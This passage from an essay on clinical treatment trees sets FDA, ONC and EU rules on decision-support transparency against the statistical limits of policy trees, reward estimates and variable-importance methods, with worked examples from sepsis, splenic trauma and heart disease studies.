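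The guidance also leaves open how much evidence the tree needs. FDA recommends describing the results of validation studies but sets no minimum for what they must show. If the researchers had only estimated outcomes from past records, the company could disclose that, and a careful doctor would see that the evidence was weak. FDA does not make clear whether that disclosure would be enough.

FDA expects the relevance of medical information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. Kidney function clearly matters to the choice of a diabetes drug, but the relevance of a 94-kilogram weight threshold that an algorithm found in hospital records is less clear. FDA does not discuss whether publishing the tree in a journal would make such a threshold accepted.

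Now suppose the company adapts the tree to rank treatment options for bleeding patients in the trauma bay, again with four splits and equally thorough documentation. Researchers have published trees for trauma care, so the case is plausible. This version fails the independent-review criterion, even though a doctor could answer its four yes/no questions in a few seconds. FDA makes no exception for short trees, and a doctor treating a bleeding patient doesn't have time to review the data and studies behind the tree.

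FDA does not consider that the trauma team could study the documentation in advance. Doing so would probably not help, because FDA excludes software based on the kind of decision it supports. The company could still seek authorisation for the trauma tree as a device.

The last product is a random forest of 500 trees that ranks the same diabetes drugs. Its developers ran a cluster randomised trial in 60 clinics and found fewer complications where doctors had access to it. They publish the full results, list every input and describe the training data, but they can't give a doctor a readable account of how the forest combined a particular patient's measurements.

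Several parts of the guidance favour this product. FDA lists machine learning among the general approaches that a developer may summarise, and its recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software". The trial also provides better validation results than the diabetes tree has. But FDA faulted the mammogram software partly for not showing the key variables. It concluded that this fault and two others, "taken together", prevented independent review, so the example doesn't show whether missing key variables would be enough to prevent it on their own.

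To be safe, the developers might add a bar chart of variable importance for each patient. The FDA does not specify whether a post hoc explanation counts, or how closely it must match the model. The forest might then qualify because of a chart that adds nothing to the evidence of benefit and could mislead in the ways Rudin describes.

The diabetes tree could therefore reach clinics without FDA review and without any study of patients treated according to it, while the forest, which has been tested in a trial, might need authorisation. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the exemption is meant for software that leaves the decision to the doctor's own judgment, and the forest's developers could offer their trial as evidence if they had to seek authorisation. But exempt status doesn't show that a treatment policy works.

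### The certification rule for health records

For a short time, another federal rule required some developers to document their models whether or not FDA regulated them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets criteria for certified health record systems, which American hospitals and doctors need to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes the rule, which required these systems to provide "source attributes" for decision support by the end of 2024. These included a tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data, written in plain language and accessible to the user on screen.

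The duty covered predictive tools only when developers supplied them as part of certified health IT, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It would not have covered a treatment tree that a hospital built itself.

In December 2025, the agency proposed to abolish the requirement. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy on AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The requirement had then been in force for about a year, which left little time to demonstrate its utility. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

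ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It kept many of the other requirements it had proposed to remove, but went ahead with this removal. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the revised criterion removes all source-attribute requirements and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that developers may still have to provide similar information under customer contracts, FDA requirements or nondiscrimination laws.

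### European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions usually falls into a risk class that requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classes AI in such devices as high-risk. A learned diabetes tree would probably count as AI, and its developers would then have the same duties as the forest's developers. The tree's readability might help them meet those duties but would not exempt them.

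Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The words "where applicable" appear to allow systems that have little such capacity.

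Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and decide to disregard or override the output. This comes close to the fifth premise of the argument for inspection, that clinicians who see the logic accept sound recommendations and reject unsound ones. But the article only requires developers to make good oversight possible, and a doctor who can override a bad recommendation may still follow it.

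Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation, but it rarely applies to treatment. It covers decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and eligibility for public health services. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Software that recommends a diabetes drug is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a patient who disagreed with the choice of drug could not usually rely on Article 86.

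The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

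The Court held that handing over a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that the company could instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is easy to do with a small tree. The woman with septic shock, or her family, could learn how much lower her lactate would have had to be for the tree to recommend waiting, but not whether waiting gave her the better chance of surviving.

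The GDPR right is also limited mainly to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. This excludes decisions a doctor makes after weighing a recommendation, but may include those of a doctor who approves every recommendation automatically. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where the lender relied heavily on it.

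### What independent review means in law

None of these American or European texts requires a developer to show a tree's splits or treats readable splits as evidence that a treatment helps. FDA comes closest when it refers to logic and key variables, but it lists validation study results as a separate item, so a developer who supplied a complete tree without those results would omit part of what FDA recommends.

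Under the American statute, independent review means that a doctor has what they need to reach their own judgment, whether or not that judgment is correct. Two doctors might read the full documentation for the diabetes tree and respond differently. One follows its ranking for a patient because the kidney threshold fits her experience, while the other ignores the ranking because all the data came from one hospital. Both have independently reviewed the basis for the ranking, and the software can qualify for the exemption regardless of which doctor is right about the drug.

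## What a split in a treatment tree claims

People who argue for inspection assume that clinicians can learn from a tree's splits what the developers claim about a treatment, and on what grounds. A published tree for treating injured spleens is a good test of this assumption. In *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma*, Panossian, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained policy trees on American trauma records from 2013 to 2019. The trees choose between removing the spleen (splenectomy), blocking its artery through a catheter (embolisation) and observation.

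For adults who arrive with a systolic blood pressure below 70, the tree splits first on the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic pressure) and then on whether the patient received a red blood cell transfusion within an hour. It recommends splenectomy for patients who had a shock index of 1.551 or higher and received the transfusion, and embolisation for the rest.

A surgeon can follow this in a few seconds and will notice that it departs from the guidelines, which advise immediate open surgery for unstable patients. She would then want to know why the developers think embolisation is safer. She won't find the answer in the splits, because the reasons come from an earlier stage of training.

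### Estimating outcomes that nobody observed

Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020), in *Optimal Policy Trees*, describe the method that Panossian and colleagues later used to estimate how each patient would have fared under every treatment. It produces these numbers, called reward estimates, in three steps:

1. For each treatment, developers train a model on the patients who received it, to predict the outcome from recorded characteristics. They then apply every model to every patient.
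2. They train another model to estimate each patient's chance of receiving each treatment, given the same characteristics.
3. They combine the two results into one number for each patient and treatment.

For patient i and treatment t, the formula is:

Γᵢₜ = ŷᵢₜ + 1{zᵢ = t} × (yᵢ − ŷᵢₜ) / p̂ᵢₜ

Here ŷᵢₜ is the predicted outcome, yᵢ the observed outcome, p̂ᵢₜ the patient's estimated chance of receiving treatment t, and zᵢ the treatment she received. The term 1{zᵢ = t} equals 1 if that treatment was t and 0 otherwise. The reward estimate is therefore the prediction alone for any treatment the patient did not receive. For the one she did receive, the formula adds the prediction's error divided by her estimated chance of receiving it.

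Suppose death again counts as 1 and survival as 0, and the models estimate that a patient has a 0.20 risk of death with vasopressin and had a 0.05 chance of receiving it. If she received the drug and died, her reward estimate for vasopressin is 0.20 + 0.80/0.05 = 16.2. If she received it and survived, the estimate is 0.20 − 0.20/0.05 = −3.8. If she never received it, the estimate is 0.20.

The scores make sense only as averages, because no patient's risk of death can be 1,620% or negative. In the average, each treated patient represents 20 similar patients, 19 of whom did not receive the drug. Suppose five of 100 similar patients received vasopressin and one of those five died. The treated patient who died scores 16.2, the four treated survivors score −3.8 each, and the 95 untreated patients score 0.20 each. The average is 0.20, which matches the death rate among the treated.

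Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust, because it is accurate if either of the two models is. If the outcome model had wrongly predicted a risk of 0.10, the average for the same 100 patients would still be 0.20, because correcting for the errors in the five treated patients adds back the missing 0.10. The average would also be 0.20 if the prediction were right but the estimated chance of treatment were wrongly 0.10. With both mistakes, it would be 0.15. Double robustness does not protect against a confounder missing from the records, because both models use the same recorded characteristics.

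### How a few patients can decide a leaf

Dividing by a small chance of treatment gives a few patients great influence. Suppose the 100 patients above form one leaf, and their estimated risk without vasopressin is 25%. The recommendation for the whole leaf then depends on what happened to the five who received the drug:

| Deaths among the five treated | Estimated risk with vasopressin | Estimated risk without it | Recommendation |
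|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | Start |
| 1 | 20% | 25% | Start |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | Wait |

One more death would change the recommendation for everyone who reaches this leaf. If the true risk with the drug is 20%, two or more of the five would die about 26% of the time. So even with accurate models and no confounding, the leaf would recommend the worse option in about a quarter of databases like this one.

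The spleen tree has a leaf that depends on almost as few patients. Of the 273 patients with a shock index below 1.551, only 21 had embolisation, the treatment that the leaf recommends. Three of them died (14%), and two more deaths would have raised the mortality to 24%. A standard 95% confidence interval for their mortality runs from about 3% to 36%, and the upper end is close to the 36.46% mortality of all patients who arrived with such low pressure. The developers required at least 20 patients in each leaf, but that minimum applied to all treatments combined, so it doesn't guarantee enough patients who had the recommended one.

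Panossian and colleagues deserve credit for printing the observed mortality under each treatment below the tree, since readers could not otherwise have found the 21 patients. But those raw rates do not correct for differences between the groups. The shading of the leaves could also mislead, because the paper describes darker leaves as more confident prescriptions, although darker shading marks a larger estimated difference between treatments. The invented leaf would be darkest if none of the five treated patients died, but the estimated difference of 25 percentage points would still be based on only five treated patients.

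Developers can reduce this noise by smoothing the reward estimates before they grow the tree. In simulations motivated by infant mortality, Hatamyar and Kreif's *Policy Learning with Rare Outcomes* (2023) found that trees trained on smoothed estimates of each person's treatment effect always did better than trees trained directly on doubly robust scores. The best estimator probably depends on the data. In later simulations, *Covariate Balancing Value Estimation for Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) found the usual doubly robust approach adequate when the sample was small or a simple outcome model was credible. A new estimator did better when the outcome and treatment models were both wrong and the sample was at least moderate, because its estimates had less systematic error and so ranked candidate rules more accurately. Two teams with the same records could therefore defensibly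 choose different estimators and get different trees.

### From reward estimates to a tree

Once every patient has a reward estimate for every treatment, the algorithm looks for the tree with the best total. Any candidate tree sorts the patients into leaves. Within each leaf, the algorithm adds up the reward estimates under each treatment and assigns the treatment with the lowest sum. If π(xᵢ) is the treatment that the tree gives a patient with characteristics xᵢ, the algorithm tries to minimise

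Σᵢ Γᵢ,π(xᵢ) + α × (number of splits)

The constant α sets the penalty for each split.

The number of possible trees grows so quickly that many programs use a greedy search. They choose the best first split, then the best split within each resulting group, and never revisit an earlier choice. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) notes that greedy methods handle large datasets well but often return trees that are not the best available.

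Greedy searches do worst when two variables matter only in combination. In a hypothetical example, four groups of 100 patients are divided by high or low lactate and high or low norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin prevents ten deaths in the group where both are high and ten where both are low, but causes ten in each of the other two. Splitting on either variable alone produces two halves in which benefit and harm cancel out, so a greedy search finds no gain from either split. A search that considers both levels of the tree together can find one that gives vasopressin only to the two groups that benefit, preventing 20 deaths.

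In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2017) simulated a pattern like this one. Even with a search over whole trees, the trees did not consistently split in roughly the right places until the data included somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 simulated people. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data. They caution that the proof covers only methods that find the exact best tree. In *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018) extended such guarantees to more than two treatments and gave two exact search methods, one of which can save time by trying only some of the thresholds for each variable.

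Amram and colleagues use a search that repeatedly revises parts of a whole tree. They call the resulting trees globally optimal, although the search doesn't by itself prove that no better tree exists. When they used policy trees to set grocery prices, greedy trees raised estimated revenue by 65.9% and theirs raised it by 77.1%. In their simulations with discrete treatments, their method had the largest advantage when the treatment's effect followed a complicated pattern, and the two methods did about equally well when the pattern was simple.

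The best tree of a permitted size may still be a poor policy. In one simulation by Amram and colleagues, the treatment effect was a curved function of several variables. Trees of up to five levels stopped improving well short of the best possible decisions, however much training data was used, while forests came much closer. A clinician can't tell from a finished tree how thorough the search was, or how much benefit was lost by limiting its size.

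### Where the reason for a recommendation lies

Some older methods estimated outcomes and chose treatments in a single tree. Amram and colleagues point out that this made the tree harder to interpret, because some splits were made to improve the estimates and others to separate patients who needed different treatments. Training a policy tree on reward estimates that are already complete avoids this problem because every split then helps choose a treatment, but the tree no longer contains the evidence for that choice.

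Panossian and colleagues used random forests to predict mortality and to estimate the probability of receiving each treatment. The surgeon can follow the policy through two splits, but the judgment that embolisation is safer comes from the forests, which are black boxes that she never sees.

Amram and colleagues argue that the transparency of trees lets people "identify and correct flaws in the model". This is true of some flaws, such as a treatment assigned to patients who can't tolerate it. But suppose the forest underestimates deaths after embolisation in patients over 80, because few of them had the procedure. The policy tree might then have a slightly higher threshold for the shock index. The surgeon would have no reason to find 1.6 more suspicious than 1.5, and age would not appear in the diagram. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), which derives treatment rules for people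 with both HIV and hepatitis C, warns that even slight violations of assumptions such as unconfoundedness can seriously bias the estimated effects.

The reward estimates can also depend on variables that developers deliberately left out of the tree. Athey and Wager analysed GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme, using records of 19,170 people with 28 characteristics each. White registrants were more likely than others to be placed in the programme (81% against 76%), and they earned more without it. The analysis therefore had to adjust for race, although the law forbids using race to decide who gets a place. Athey and Wager used race and gender to compute the reward estimates, then left both out of the tree. This is sensible, but somebody who read only the tree would not know that its recommendations depended on an adjustment for race.

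They also subtracted a cost of about $140 in quarterly income from each person's estimated benefit, roughly the programme's average effect. A leaf marked "do not treat" could therefore include people who would gain $100 a quarter from the programme. In a medical tree, "wait" could mean that the drug is harmful, that it does nothing, or that its benefit is below a threshold the developers chose. A clinician needs the definition of the reward to tell these apart.

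### Why a split is not a claim about its variable

The algorithm chooses the tree with the best total score among those it considers, and that tree can split on a variable that has no influence on the treatment's effect. A doctor who reads "lactate above 2: start vasopressin" therefore can't conclude from the split alone that lactate determines whether the drug works.

A tree can split on a variable that has no bearing on whether a treatment works if that variable is correlated with one that does. Suppose vasopressin helps only patients whose norepinephrine dose is above 0.25, and that lactate is high in 90% of patients above that dose and low in 90% of the rest. A tree that splits on lactate would then treat nine in ten patients correctly. If only a few dozen patients received vasopressin, chance could easily make the lactate split look slightly better than the dose split, and the algorithm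 would choose it. Splitting on lactate would work nearly as well as splitting on dose in the hospitals that supplied the data, but it would do worse in a hospital with many liver patients, whose lactate can be high for other reasons.

A variable's absence from the tree is also poor evidence that it doesn't matter. Age may greatly raise the risk of death, but if it raises the risk equally with and without the drug, it doesn't help in choosing a treatment. Amram and colleagues simulated a case in which five of ten characteristics influenced the outcome but only one determined which option was better, so the correct policy tree had a single split. A variable that does affect the choice can also be missing because another variable carries most of its information, the size limit left no room for it, or the developers excluded it.

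Changing a tree's size limit alone can change which variables appear in it. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) trained policy trees on data from an experiment with public health insurance in Oregon. In the two-level tree, the rules for assigning insurance used sex, household size and an age threshold of 47. In the three-level tree, the listed rules used only age, with thresholds of 26, 31, 38 and 50. Whether a variable appears in a tree therefore doesn't establish whether it is important, since allowing one more level of questions did not make sex unimportant.

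Researchers sometimes describe the variables a tree chooses in terms that suggest they cause the treatment to work better. Shah, Hatamyar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the heterogeneous impacts of Indonesia’s conditional cash transfer scheme (PKH)*, report which characteristics their policy trees select as "the most important decision criteria for treatment allocation". The phrase is accurate if it refers to how the tree allocates people, but it would be wrong to infer that these characteristics make the scheme work better. Shah and colleagues also look for the characteristics that best predict the size of the benefit, and compare the people who gained most with those who gained least.

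Thresholds need similar caution. For a patient with a systolic pressure of 68 who has already had a transfusion, the spleen tree recommends embolisation at a heart rate of 105 (shock index 1.544) and splenectomy at 106 (shock index 1.559). The tree splits at 1.551 because that threshold happened to give the best total in the training data; nothing in the body changes at that value. Panossian and colleagues round the threshold to 1.5 in their abstract, so a surgeon who followed the abstract would remove the spleen in both cases.

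This matters less when a treatment's benefit changes gradually, because the two options are then about equally good near a well-placed threshold, and a patient on the wrong side loses little. But the surgeon can't tell from the number 1.551 whether the benefit changes gradually or whether the threshold is well placed.

### Different trees from nearly the same data

Researchers have long known that greedily grown trees are unstable, as *Policy-Oriented Binary Classification* (2025) notes. A small change in the data can change the first split and therefore everything below it. A more thorough search doesn't remove the problem if two different trees have almost the same total.

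Suppose an algorithm compares two one-split trees on the records of 1,000 patients. Tree A starts vasopressin when lactate is above 2, and its reward estimates add up to 212.0 deaths. Tree B starts it when the norepinephrine dose is above 0.25, and its estimates add up to 214.5. The algorithm chooses A because its total is lower. Now suppose one patient is removed from the records. She had a high lactate and a low norepinephrine dose. She was unlikely to receive vasopressin, but she did and survived. Her reward estimate is −3.8 under A, which would give her vasopressin, and 0.25 under B, which would not. Without her, A's total rises to 215.8 and B's falls to 214.25, so the algorithm chooses B.

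Each tree would look reasonable to an intensivist, but for the 64-year-old woman with a lactate of 3.1 and a dose of 0.2, tree A recommends starting vasopressin and tree B recommends waiting. Estimated mortality differs by a quarter of a percentage point between the two policies, and both estimates come from the patients used for training, which makes both policies look better than they are.

Athey and Wager found this kind of instability in the GAIN data. They trained ten one-split trees, leaving out a different tenth of the people each time, so any two training sets shared about 89% of their members. Six of the trees assigned places to high-school graduates, and the other four assigned them to people with children. Someone shown only one tree could have built a persuasive account of why education or parenthood, depending on the tree, helps people benefit from training.

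Athey and Wager's two-level trees were more stable. The tree trained on all the data used the graduation rule for people who had been in paid work three quarters before the programme, and the rule about children for everyone else. When they retrained such trees on parts of the data, the new trees mostly assigned places to the same people as the full tree, which matters more to patients than whether the diagrams look alike.

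Two trees can also look different but represent the same policy. A tree that splits on lactate and then dose, and recommends vasopressin only if both are high, gives every patient the same recommendation as a tree that makes those splits in the opposite order. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) gives a way to detect such duplicates, so that researchers can count distinct policies instead of diagrams. For treatment trees, *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) draws statistical conclusions only about a policy's value, because different trees may represent the same policy. A doctor who attaches meaning to a tree's first split may therefore be interpreting an arbitrary choice of order.

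Even without the duplicates, many different trees may perform almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the term to Leo Breiman, who in 2001 borrowed the title of Akira Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose score is close to the best. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines "close" as within a chosen percentage of the best score, and lists the trees in order, starting with the best. With tree A's total of 212.0 as the best score and a margin of 3%, the set would contain every tree with a total up to about 218.4, including tree B.

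These sets can contain a huge number of trees, according to *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), and computing them used to take a lot of time and memory. The method in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) found the best tree for one dataset in under three minutes, while an earlier program took more than 20 hours. Most earlier methods also required researchers to first convert measurements such as lactate into a few yes/no categories. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with the continuous values, and its experiments show that researchers who use coarse categories can miss many near-best trees and some important variables. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) avoids listing the trees, and describes how other researchers have used such sets to study which variables matter and whether a simpler model exists.

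Most of this work concerns trees that predict a recorded outcome, so researchers can score each tree against known answers. A treatment tree's score is itself an estimate, so a fair set of alternative trees would also have to allow for error in the reward estimates, and would probably be larger.

Developers could search such a set for a tree without the splits that doctors object to, but doctors' approval of that tree would again be weak evidence. It might be better to tell the woman's doctor how many of the near-best trees recommend starting vasopressin now and how many recommend waiting. An even division would clearly show that the data do not settle the question, which no single tree could show. Agreement among all the trees would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same reward estimates and would share any error in them.

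## What variable importance and surrogate trees show

Even if errors went into building it, a single tree satisfies the second premise of the argument for inspection, which is that the clinician sees what the model computes.

The premise is much less secure for forests, neural networks and policies learned by reinforcement learning. Developers of these models usually show clinicians a ranking of variables or a surrogate tree. Both come from a separate calculation and contain only some of the information in the model.

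### Three ways to score a variable

Impurity importance measures how well splits on a variable sort patients into groups with the same answer. If a share p of a group is marked "start vasopressin", the group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when every patient has the same answer. Suppose 100 patients are evenly mixed, and a split on lactate produces two groups of 50, one with 40 patients marked "start" and the other with 10. The split lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32, a reduction of 0.18. Lactate's importance in a forest is the sum of these reductions over every split on lactate, weighted by the number of patients at each split.

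This measure favours variables with many possible thresholds. A forest can split lactate in dozens of places but sex in only one, so lactate has more chances to separate the training patients by luck. Even a column of random numbers can outrank a yes/no variable that has a small real influence.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one variable no longer carries information. Developers shuffle that variable's values among the patients, keep the other variables unchanged and run the model again. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the variable's importance is 20 percentage points.

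This test can miss the importance of correlated variables. For example, a model might recommend starting vasopressin when at least two of three blood pressure readings (systolic, mean and diastolic) are low. If the three are always low together in the data, shuffling any one of them changes no recommendation, because the other two still determine the result. All three get an importance of zero, even though the model uses only blood pressure.

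SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, works on one patient at a time. It takes the gap between the model's output for her and its average output, and divides the gap among her variables. To do so, it reveals her values one by one and records how far each changes the expected output. Because the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders:

φⱼ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

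Here φⱼ is the SHAP value of variable j, S is the set of variables already revealed, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those are known.

A rule might start vasopressin only if lactate is above 2 and the norepinephrine dose is above 0.25. If half of all patients exceed each threshold, independently, the rule treats 25% of them. For a woman with a lactate of 3.1 and a dose of 0.2, the rule recommends waiting. If her lactate is considered first, the expected output rises from 25% to 50%, and her dose then lowers it to zero. If her dose is considered first, the output falls from 25% to zero and her lactate changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, lactate gets +12.5 percentage points and dose gets −37.5. Her lactate therefore appears as a reason to start the drug, although at her current dose no lactate result could change the recommendation.

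Correlated variables also cause problems for SHAP, because developers must decide how to fill in the values not yet revealed. Drawing them at random from all patients creates impossible patients, such as one whose diastolic pressure exceeds her systolic. Drawing them from similar patients avoids this, but can give credit to a variable the model never uses because it helps predict one the model does use.

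### Equal importance, opposite recommendations

Consider two rules. One starts vasopressin if lactate is above 2, and the other starts it if lactate is 2 or below. They disagree about every patient. If half of the patients have a lactate above 2, the scores for lactate are as follows:

| | Start if above 2 | Start if 2 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in impurity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in accuracy after shuffling | 50 points | 50 points |
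| Average size of SHAP value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recommendation at a lactate of 3.1 | Start | Wait |

A doctor who saw lactate at the top of either list would probably approve, since lactate matters in septic shock, but couldn't tell from the list which rule the model was using. A chart of the woman's own SHAP values would show the difference, because lactate would get +0.5 under one rule and −0.5 under the other. The usual summary chart loses these signs because it averages the absolute values over all patients.

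The list also omits thresholds. A rule that starts the drug only above a lactate of 4 would again produce a list containing only lactate. The list also doesn't show how variables combine. Suppose one rule requires both a high lactate and a high dose, another requires either, and half of the patients are above each threshold, as before. The two variables get the same scores under both rules, but the first rule treats 25% of patients and the second treats 75%.

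Even signed values for a single patient don't show what a model would recommend after her next blood test. Suppose two models use only lactate, and patients fall into four equal groups: below 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, and above 4. Model A starts vasopressin in the two highest groups, and model B starts it in the two middle groups. Each treats half of all patients, including the woman, so any attribution method whose scores must add up to the gap between her output and the average has to give lactate +0.5 in both models. Yet if her next lactate is 4.5, model A still recommends the drug and model B recommends waiting. If it is 1.5, the recommendations are reversed.

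A ranking may also accurately describe a model that predicts the wrong thing. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, Santana, Katayama and colleagues (2026) studied a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. They trained a model on patients who took the drug spironolactone, to predict who would improve. SHAP ranked symptom severity and a quality-of-life score highest, and patients who started out worse had a better predicted chance of improving. A cardiologist would find that sensible, but the ranking did not show whether these patients would improve because of the drug or would have improved anyway. When the researchers added the placebo group, they found no clear evidence that the drug helped the predicted responders more than the others (p = 0.17). They concluded that the model had mainly picked out patients who would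 have improved without the drug.

### The AI Clinician's two lists

The AI Clinician is an early case in which researchers used importance lists to argue that a treatment policy made clinical sense. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital:

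1. They cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 states, so that blocks with similar values of the 48 variables shared a state.
2. They divided the doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. For every state and action, they counted which states patients moved to next, leaving out moves that occurred fewer than five times.
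4. They set a reward of 100 for survival and a penalty of 100 for death within 90 days, and calculated which action in each state had the highest expected total.

The resulting policy is a table of 750 states, with one pair of doses for each. The software assigns a new patient to the state whose average values across 48 variables are closest to hers. Anyone could print this table, but a doctor can't compare a state defined by 48 averages with clinical practice.

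The researchers therefore trained random forests to predict, from a patient's variables, whether the patient would receive each drug. They trained one set on the doctors' decisions and another on the AI Clinician's, then compared how important each variable was in the two sets. They concluded that the AI Clinician's decisions were "clinically interpretable and relied primarily on sensible clinical and biological parameters".

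This comparison could have exposed a policy that depended heavily on a variable that made no clinical sense. If an administrative code had ranked near the top for the AI Clinician and near the bottom for the doctors, the researchers would have had good reason to look for a fault in the data. A list with no sign of poor circulation would also have deserved a closer look, though correlated variables might have explained the absence.

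Most other faults would have left the lists unchanged. The forests predicted only whether a patient received a drug, so a policy that multiplied every vasopressor dose by ten would have had the same importances. The lists also don't show how often the policy treats. By comparing the doses directly, the researchers found that patients in the test hospitals had received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician would have given them 30% of the time. The lists also wouldn't show that the policy ignores a patient's earlier states, which, as Habli and colleagues point out, could lead it to recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose.

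Jeter and colleagues criticised the variable-importance lists by describing a hypothetical policy that withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The score for other illnesses would rank high, just as it would for a policy that treats those patients more intensively. The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the example showed why the method was appropriate, because they wanted to know which variables lead to a decision "regardless of whether the decision is to give or not to give a drug". They agreed that the lists do not make recommendations interpretable for an individual patient, and stressed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

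The reply describes the method accurately, but it makes the earlier conclusion hard to defend, because a doctor can't judge whether a decision is sensible without knowing what the decision is. The same reply gives a figure that would have helped more than either list. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the combination of doses that the AI Clinician recommends. In the other 237, at most 5% had. An intensivist checking the policy could start with those 237 states.

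Komorowski and colleagues also accepted their critics' description of the comparison as a way to find the main factors behind disagreements between doctors and the policy. The two lactate rules are a counterexample because they have identical lists but never make the same recommendation. A more direct approach would be to train one forest to predict whether the doctor and the policy disagree about a patient, and then look at the patients they disagree about.

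Later work used "importance" in yet another sense. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice. They displayed the five variables on which a patient was closest to the average for her state. Those variables show how she is typical of that state, but they don't explain why the policy assigns it a particular dose.

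### Similar lists, different prescriptions

In *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the same kind of comparison to patients with narrowed heart arteries, using 13,762 admissions from the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. Each day, their neural network recommended which of 500 drugs a patient should take. They trained it with an objective that gave 60% of the weight to imitating the doctors' prescriptions and 40% to raising the expected reward.

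Guo and colleagues again fitted random forests to the doctors' decisions and to the model's. Six variables were in the top ten on both lists: heart rhythm, white blood cell count, urine output, platelet count, a coma score and age. The doctors' other four were weight, calcium and two measures of kidney function. The model's were haemoglobin, albumin, a clotting test and an enzyme released by damaged tissue. They concluded, in the same words as the AI Clinician paper, that both policies were clinically interpretable and relied on sensible parameters.

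The prescriptions overlapped much less than the lists. Their Jaccard coefficient, the number of drugs on both prescriptions divided by the number on either, averaged 0.31. The doctors prescribed about 23 drugs a day and the model recommended about 27. At those numbers, a coefficient of 0.31 means the two prescriptions share about 12 drugs, while the model drops about 11 of the doctor's choices and adds about 15 others. A cardiologist would want to know which drugs differ, but the importance lists don't include that information.

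Each policy had one variable-importance ranking for all 500 drugs. The clotting test may rank high because it matters for heparin, which slows clotting. But it would also rank high if the model recommended heparin for patients whose blood already clotted too slowly.

The neural network used each patient's diagnoses, but the researchers left them out of the forests, so diagnoses could not appear on the lists. When Guo and colleagues retrained the network without diagnoses, its overlap with the doctors' prescriptions fell from 0.31 to 0.22, and the estimated death rate rose from 6.4% to 7.4%. The forests had to imitate decisions based partly on data they lacked, so they may have ranked some variables as important only because those variables correlate with certain diseases.

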